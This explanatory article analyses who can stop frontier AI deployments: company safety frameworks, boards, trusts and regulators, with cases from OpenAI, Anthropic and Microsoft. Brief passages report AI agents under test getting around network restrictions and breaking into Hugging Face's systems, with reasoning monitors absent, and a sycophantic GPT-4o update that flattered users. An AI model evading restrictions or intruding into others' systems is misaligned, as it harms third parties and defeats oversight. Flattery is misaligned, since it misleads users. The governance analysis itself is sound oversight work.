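# Veto and approval structures for high-risk AI deployment

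## What is a veto over an AI deployment decision?

A veto over an AI deployment decision is the power to stop a company from releasing or using an AI model, even when others want to go ahead. The word is Latin for "I forbid", and the practice dates to the Roman Republic, where a single tribune of the plebs could block a magistrate's act or a decree of the Senate. In the AI industry, possible holders include an executive or review group inside the company, its board of directors, a trust with rights over the board, and a government regulator. How effective the veto is depends on rules that outsiders rarely notice, such as what happens when the holder doesn't respond in time.

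The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies build them. It also reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such decisions are a natural subject for a veto because the evidence is incomplete, the possible harm is large, and the people who built the model want to release it.

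### Which decisions can someone stop?

A company makes several separate decisions in releasing a model, and a veto over one of them does not extend to the others.

The earliest decision open to veto is whether to train a model, or to train it further. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States modelled on aircraft certification, would require a company to get a regulator's authorisation before starting a training run above a large threshold of computation. One reason for requiring approval before training is the risk of theft. Training produces the model's weights, a massive set of numbers that determine its behaviour and are effectively a single computer file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, even if the company has never released it.

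Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, since a company that automates its own researchers' work can pull further ahead of its rivals. They think some systems may never be released outside the company. A veto over "release to the public" does not cover internal deployment. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release, but often only under a particular reading.

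External deployment means making a model available to users outside the company. The company can start by giving a few selected customers limited access and later move to general release. In both cases the model usually stays on servers the company controls, and users send it requests through an app or an interface for other software. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting small because the company can update or shut down every instance of a hosted model with little disruption while only a few customers use it.

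Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can undo the release. Hosting platforms can remove the model, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, copies survive wherever people have stored or rehosted them, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) traces the problem to training, when developers make choices that affect the risk of the public weights and that they cannot revise afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours releasing weights in tiers, therefore concludes that a company should not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

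The word "veto" doesn't fit withdrawal well, because a veto only stops others from acting, while taking a model out of service requires someone to act. A body that is supposed to be able to end a deployment therefore needs either the power to order its withdrawal or an approval that expires on a set date unless the body renews it.

### Approval before release and recall after it

An approval gate is a point that a model cannot pass until a named person or body approves it. A recall, by contrast, withdraws a product after release if it does harm. *Certified Safe* gives an example of the harm that can occur before a recall is complete. In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a medicine for throat infections, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a deadly poison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent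 out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists, but by the time they had collected the last 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Carpenter (2024), a political scientist at Harvard, describes the core of the FDA system as mandatory experiments linked to a regulator's veto. This kind of scheme is called approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, see several reasons to think that a simple version of it would suit the risks of frontier AI poorly. One difference between drugs and AI models is how they can be recalled. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, which is much easier than recalling a drug, but it cannot switch off weights that other people hold. The only way to control those is to require approval before they are published.

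A gate can err by passing an unsafe model (a wrongful release) or by stopping a safe one (a wrongful refusal). A wrongful refusal harms the company and everyone who would have used the model.

### Advice, delay, audit and publication

Much of what companies and governments call oversight falls short of a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from the ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a halt. It argues that control requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action while it still matters. The paper concludes that, at most frontier laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

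A decision-maker may lawfully ignore the conclusion of an advisory review. An audit checks whether an organisation or system complies with a standard or procedure, but the model can still be released after a damning finding. Publication puts pressure on a company through its customers, investors and staff, but the company still decides whether to deploy. A power to delay deployment is harder to classify. In an industry where new models overtake old ones within months, a six-month hold may come close to a refusal, while a two-week hold is mostly an inconvenience.

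Objections can matter even without a formal refusal. An executive who respects her advisers may drop a launch on their word, and Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use a stop. But such changes depend on the consent of the person being challenged, and a veto exists for cases where that person does not consent.

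### The parts of a veto

Seven questions describe any veto, whoever holds it:

1. What triggers it?
2. What does the holder see?
3. Who votes, and by what rule?
4. What happens if the holder says nothing?
5. Who can override a refusal?
6. How does a refusal end?
7. Who can dismiss the holder?

The trigger is the event that brings a decision before the veto holder. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three: starting a training run above a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. They add that wording the triggers so that nothing ever meets them would defeat such a list. Many developers now publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place when a model has them. These thresholds can serve as triggers, but they are of little use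 as a veto unless the framework also names someone who can refuse.

A veto holder's information matters as much as their formal powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in 2026, in which AI agents under test got around network restrictions. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but only an audit in July revealed its wider significance. During those two months, someone with full power to halt the tests would have had little reason to do so. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies with whoever has the information. If a committee with a veto knows only what the launch team chooses to report, the launch team may hold the real authority.

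The voting rule determines how many people must object to block a deployment. Before a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any one station holds the launch, whereas a five-person committee that decides by majority needs three votes to refuse. When fewer objections are needed, fewer unsafe models are released, but more safe ones are delayed.

The default rule determines whether a release goes ahead or waits when the veto holder does not respond. American drug law has used both defaults. Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA article on the drug amendments of 1962, explains that a company could previously sell a new drug 60 days after filing if the agency did not object. The amendments gave the agency 180 days and, more importantly, ended automatic approval, so that a drug needed an affirmative decision. The FDA could refuse a drug under either rule, but after the amendments an overworked examiner's inaction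 held drugs up instead of letting them through.

An override sets aside a veto. Two-thirds of each house of the US Congress can override a presidential veto, while nobody can override a veto by a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each AI laboratory publish a map of who holds each power to stop a deployment, who can override it, and which body must be told about the override.

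Refusals also need a way to end, whether by new evidence, appeal or expiry. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank proposal for mandatory government vetting, recommends that decisions to block a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. This keeps a safe model from being blocked indefinitely because an official neglects it. But if a refusal expires and nobody has to review the model again, the veto only delays deployment.

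Dismissing the holder of a veto is one way to defeat it. When the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform in 133 BC, the Roman assembly voted him out of office. Whether the company can remove the holder also separates internal from external vetoes. An internal veto belongs to a person or body that is part of the company or that the company created. An external veto belongs to a body that the company cannot appoint, dismiss or abolish. A state bank supervisor with a desk inside the bank therefore holds an external veto, while a panel of distinguished professors whom the company selects and pays holds at most an internal one. Some arrangements fall between the two. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with supervisors whose power to halt rests on a contract, but accept that this arrangement would need legislation to last. The supervisors would be paid from a pooled fund so that no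 single laboratory pays the people who check it.

### One model under three structures

An invented example shows how these parts work together. A company plans to offer a new hosted model to the public on 2 June. On 22 May it sends its reviewers a file of test results. One test, on whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology, will not finish until 12 June. All three versions of the example have the same file and the same trigger, a planned external deployment.

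| | Advisory panel | Board committee | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five outside experts write a report | Three directors may object, by majority, until the end of 1 June | One official must approve in writing |
| If nobody answers | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release waits |
| Who can override | The chief executive, by ignoring the report | The full board, by majority | A court, on appeal |
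| Who can dismiss | The chief executive | The full board | The government |

The first difference is what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the panel never reports, the company launches on 2 June. It also launches if two of the three directors are travelling and the committee never meets, and the board's records will then show a review period that ended without objection, even though nobody reviewed anything. Under the regulator, the company can't launch the model until a letter of approval arrives. If the model turns out to be safe, that delay is a wrongful refusal for which nobody had to give a reason.

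Suppose the reviewers disagree about the missing test. Four of the five experts advise waiting, but the chief executive has the authority to launch anyway, and she does so after reading their report. On the committee, two of the three directors vote to object, which stops the launch until the full board overrides them that evening. One objection would not have stopped it. At the regulator, the official does not sign while the examiners disagree, so their disagreement has the same effect as a refusal. The company can go to court, but the model stays off the market in the meantime.

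Launch dates also move. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* account that OpenAI pressured its safety team to speed through testing in time for a launch. In the example, a rival announces a competing model and the company brings its own launch forward to 27 May, before the panel has finished its report. The effect on the committee depends on whether its rules make the company wait. If the company must hold the release until the ten days are over, it cannot launch on the new date. If the directors only have ten days in which to object, the company can launch on 27 May and receive their objection on 29 May, when the model is already in use. The directors could then ask for the model's withdrawal, but it could not be withdrawn if its weights had been openly published. Even under the stricter rule, the directors must vote without the biology test, unless the ten days start only once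 the file is complete, which would move their deadline to 22 June.

The regulator's official can refuse to sign until the last test is finished, regardless of the company's schedule, even if customers are waiting and the company keeps calling. But this approval is required only for external deployment, so the company's engineers lawfully start using the model on 27 May to write code for its successor.

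## How do AI companies decide whether to release a model?

The company that built a frontier model usually decides internally whether to release it. Some employees test the model, others judge the results, and an executive approves or rejects the release. Each company sets out its procedure in its safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for oversight among the features these frameworks share. The companies differ in whether the people who judge the risk can stop a release or can only advise against it.

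### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership. The main rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

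OpenAI's procedure starts when a planned deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Covered deployments include every frontier model the company plans to release and significant AI agents that only its employees will use. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the rules apply.

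Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

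None of these findings binds the company. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the group's output as guidance to the company's leaders. The leaders can also decide without the group. According to the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a release can go ahead even if the group is late or divided.

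The executives also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. If a member keeps objecting, the executives can decline to reappoint her when her term ends. The group conducts an advisory review, as defined in the previous section.

The group's advice still has some weight because an executive who launches against it knows that colleagues may read it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision to launch, and the board can reverse it.

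The standard the group applies can also change. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

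### Who halts development of a Critical model?

OpenAI's rule for Critical models seems more like an automatic stop. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no such standard and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and the company's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its nonprofit mission, points out that the company had still not updated its framework. The group's report concludes that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them, although the framework was meant to set them in advance.

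In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for deployment. A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for safer computer systems, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, that run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI chose which work to stop and set the conditions for restarting it. The written rule contained no standard that anyone else could use to check those choices.

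The August statement also sets a much stricter default for work in progress than applies to release decisions, where the chief executive can go ahead despite uncertainty. Automated monitors examine what models do during training and testing. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

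The difference matters because OpenAI's staff had faced such a choice a few weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June they linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July, agents from that evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A 30-minute rule would have required whoever wanted to continue to justify doing so, but only if the monitors had raised an alert. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that check its models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

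### OpenAI's second framework and the promised revision

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the California law, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

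Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its report lists several commitments that are missing or weaker, including the halt to development at the Critical threshold and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment, while the new document applies mainly to externally deployed models and covers internal use only when a model might circumvent oversight. The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators when OpenAI judges that a model needs deeper testing and such evaluators are available. Under the new document, OpenAI "may" seek their input.

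The criticism is fair on these points, but the new document is broader in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and a risk counts if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document changes little about who decides. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying it, but the company determines what is acceptable, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 procedure for the details of deployment decisions.

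OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026.

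By then, however, OpenAI had described a new practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. This would cover the internal use that a gate on public release misses. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If that wording is exact, a model could advance without going to the group.

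In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team's status matters because the Safety Advisory Group depends on reports that other people write. If fewer people investigate a model, the group has less to base an objection on, even though its formal role is unchanged.

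In November OpenAI also announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Even with full access, the assessors would assess and report, and OpenAI would still decide whether to deploy a model.

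### Anthropic's risk reports and its Responsible Scaling Officer

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the post and allowed staff to report violations to the officer anonymously.

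Under the rules in force in 2025, the chief executive and the officer jointly made the final determination on whether a model had reached a threshold and decided whether to deploy it. Both had to agree, so each had a veto, and the officer could in principle stop a release that the chief executive wanted. But the veto was internal, and the officer was one of the company's co-founders. He knew the models well and had the standing to refuse, but he also had a stake in the company's success.

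Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause and shifted the emphasis from meeting conditions fixed in advance to making a convincing argument. The policy now rests on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must make its case about the risks. It also sets rules for the reports' timing, contents, publication and outside review.

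The policy still has "veto points" for big advances in capability, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They are held by the chief executive, one other executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. On that reading, Anthropic has an internal veto that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks, although it applies to large advances and not necessarily to every release. But thezvi also stresses that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He doubts that much in it will bind a company that already intends to do what it thinks is right, and he thinks the arrangement depends mainly on trust.

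Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 3.2, from April, lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. The April changes make it harder for Anthropic to pick lenient reviewers. The reviewers still assess an argument the company wrote, though, and their criticism blocks a release only if someone with a veto acts on it.

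Anthropic's management has held a model back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, describes the decision in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints in full. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners, for cyber defence, until it had stronger safeguards in June. Amodei estimates that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. This is good evidence that executives sometimes refuse to release a model, but weaker evidence about the veto, because Amodei does not describe a disagreement.

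The critic, Nathan Calvin, had also objected that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both the framework and the new version of the policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful because rules written before anyone has seen a capability can turn out to be wrong, but it also leaves a reviewer who objects with fewer fixed rules to cite.

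### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer on paper to an approval gate. In its 2025 versions, a model that reaches a critical capability level (the company's term for a danger threshold) needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find that argument adequate before the model can go into general release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

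The February 2025 version of the framework gives three examples of bodies that could review a model: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three belong to the company, and senior executives lead the first two. A council whose approval is required has more power than OpenAI's group. But the framework doesn't specify which council must approve a given model, so a model might go to the council most inclined to approve it.

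The other large American developers leave more to executives. The table gives the arrangements in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Company | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | Can the decider overrule the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team | Yes |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Yes |
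| Amazon (February 2025) | The evaluation team, which reports to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leadership | Yes |
| xAI (August 2025) | Employees assigned as owners of particular risks | Not specified | Not specified |

These texts focus on release to customers. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law now requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal deployment as well. A company can satisfy that requirement by describing a procedure in which only an executive may refuse deployment.

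### How do outside raters score these rules?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance manage risk. They scored each framework on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each score.

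The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median there was 20 per cent and the best-practice score was 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close this gap relatively easily, because other industries have long-established governance models, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet.

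| What Stelling and colleagues looked for | Result across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0 per cent; Anthropic 75 per cent; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25 per cent each |
| A role for internal audit | Seven companies scored 0 per cent |
| A defined level of acceptable risk | Every company scored below 25 per cent |

The result for acceptable risk matters for a veto because a reviewer who refuses a release needs a standard to cite. If the framework forbids only "severe" or "unacceptable" risk, the reviewer and the chief executive can disagree about a release and both claim to be following the framework. The researchers found similar room for discretion in the rules on stopping. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

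Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They graded companies' written policies, which may be stricter or looser than their practice, and the scoring involved judgement. They also gave credit for having a commitment without measuring how good it was. A company with a cautious chief executive would score badly if its document was thin, and a framework could earn points for a risk officer who has no real influence. Since then Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has added a second framework, so the scores describe the industry at the end of 2025.

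### When testers had doubts about GPT-4o

Written procedures cannot show how a company weighs a reviewer's unease against good test results, but OpenAI described one such decision in unusual detail in May 2025. On 25 April, ten days after it published the Preparedness Framework, the company had released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

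OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, and so did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who had talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. Because the test results were favourable, the company released the model despite the testers' concerns, which they could not quantify, and later called this the wrong decision.

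The numbers were a poor guide to this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also recorded how users responded, so a model that pleased people could do well on both. Only the expert testers were in a position to notice the problem, and OpenAI gave their evidence the least weight.

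The Safety Advisory Group's procedure would probably not have helped. It applies when a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and a change in a chatbot's personality is far from any of them. Even if the group had held a binding veto, this launch would still have gone through the product team's ordinary process.

OpenAI changed that process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block one. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new versions early and give feedback. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good. An executive with the same evidence would now have clear grounds to hold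 the launch. The testers still could not hold it themselves, and would have to persuade the executive that their impression mattered more than the test results.

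## What can boards, nonprofit parents and trusts stop?

A company's directors can stop a release that its chief executive has approved. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and a director who delays a profitable product can expect them to object. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to reduce that pressure by giving another body power over the board. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects a majority of Anthropic's.

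OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can hold back a particular model. Anthropic's trust has power over the company's directors and must rely on them to stop anything. OpenAI had tried a version of each approach before 2024. It first had a review board that was supposed to approve models, and later its directors dismissed the chief executive.

Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. Witnesses testified about OpenAI's safety procedures in federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury sided with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

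### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4 in India

Microsoft invested in OpenAI and gained the right to use its models in Microsoft products. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the episode public in 2024. Microsoft first disputed his account and later confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests.

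Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified about the board at the trial. According to the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than the approach at Musk's company, xAI.

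If the model was nearly harmless, the board would probably have approved it, and skipping the review did the public little harm. But someone at Microsoft had to judge that the test could go ahead, and the board existed so that no one at either company would make that judgement alone. If people skip the review whenever they expect a model to pass, they will also skip it for models they wrongly expect to pass.

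The board had no practical way to stop Microsoft, which already had a copy of the model and a search engine to run it in. If Microsoft had needed something from the board to switch the model on, such as a software key, it could not have started the test without asking. It may also have been unclear what required the board's approval. A company can call a trial on a small share of users in one country an experiment, even though those users are members of the public using an unreleased model.

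### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more power than the Deployment Safety Board. Until 2025 the nonprofit controlled the business directly, and its directors owed no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

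The four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman needed nobody's consent, but they could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

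The directors held formal authority, but employees and Microsoft held much of the real authority because the company was worth little without its staff. The crisis also threatened a deal in which many employees were about to sell some of their shares.

Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed as interim chief executive, wrote at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The dismissal was not a failed veto of a model, so it can't show how staff would have reacted if the board had only held back one release. It does show that a board whose main tool is dismissal has to find a successor, explain itself to employees and investors, and keep the company running in the meantime. Even a successful dismissal would not have stopped a model, because the next chief executive could have released it.

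Refusing a single release is less disruptive than removing the chief executive. Employees keep their shares, and the board and management can keep working together while they argue about the evidence, so the board can use this power more than once.

The directors also had trouble knowing what was happening at OpenAI. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that former board members and an employee told the court they had raised concerns about safety processes as the organisation changed. In a video deposition shown to the jury, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, called OpenAI's original mission "deeply related" to safety. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that jurors heard the same day from Campbell, from a director who had voted for the dismissal and from an expert on nonprofit governance. All three suggested that OpenAI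 was not properly fulfilling its mission.

Altman's candour was still in dispute at the trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he was asked in cross-examination whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and he replied, "I have heard people say that". The jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right in 2023. But if directors doubt what the chief executive tells them about a model, a formal veto does not solve their problem, because they will not know when to use it.

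### What did the attorneys general require of OpenAI?

In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee authority over individual releases. Altman sat on the committee at first but stepped down that year. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that people saw his departure as giving the committee more independence. The committee has four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command.

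The committee might have lost its role when OpenAI restructured. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman said at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new company run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this plan would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority shareholder.

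OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so they could object to OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. The nonprofit kept special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

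A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets the conditions on safety. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. A contract between the company and the nonprofit must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments Delaware obtained.

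The committee could have used this power to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which fell outside the Safety Advisory Group's procedure. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's concerns cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

OpenAI also agreed that its board and the committee must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company have to justify an expensive delay to investors, but an OpenAI director who released a model to avoid that expense would be breaking the company's charter.

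This rule excludes profit as a reason, but directors can still argue for speed. A director could sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that this would be worse for humanity. She could support the release on that ground without mentioning the shareholders. The nonprofit also has financial interests. It received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions.

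The memorandum also leaves unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. Under an approval right, a release should wait for the committee's answer, while under a power to require a halt, it goes ahead unless the committee acts. The California text contains both. The contract that would settle which one applies to a given model is not public, and nor is the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

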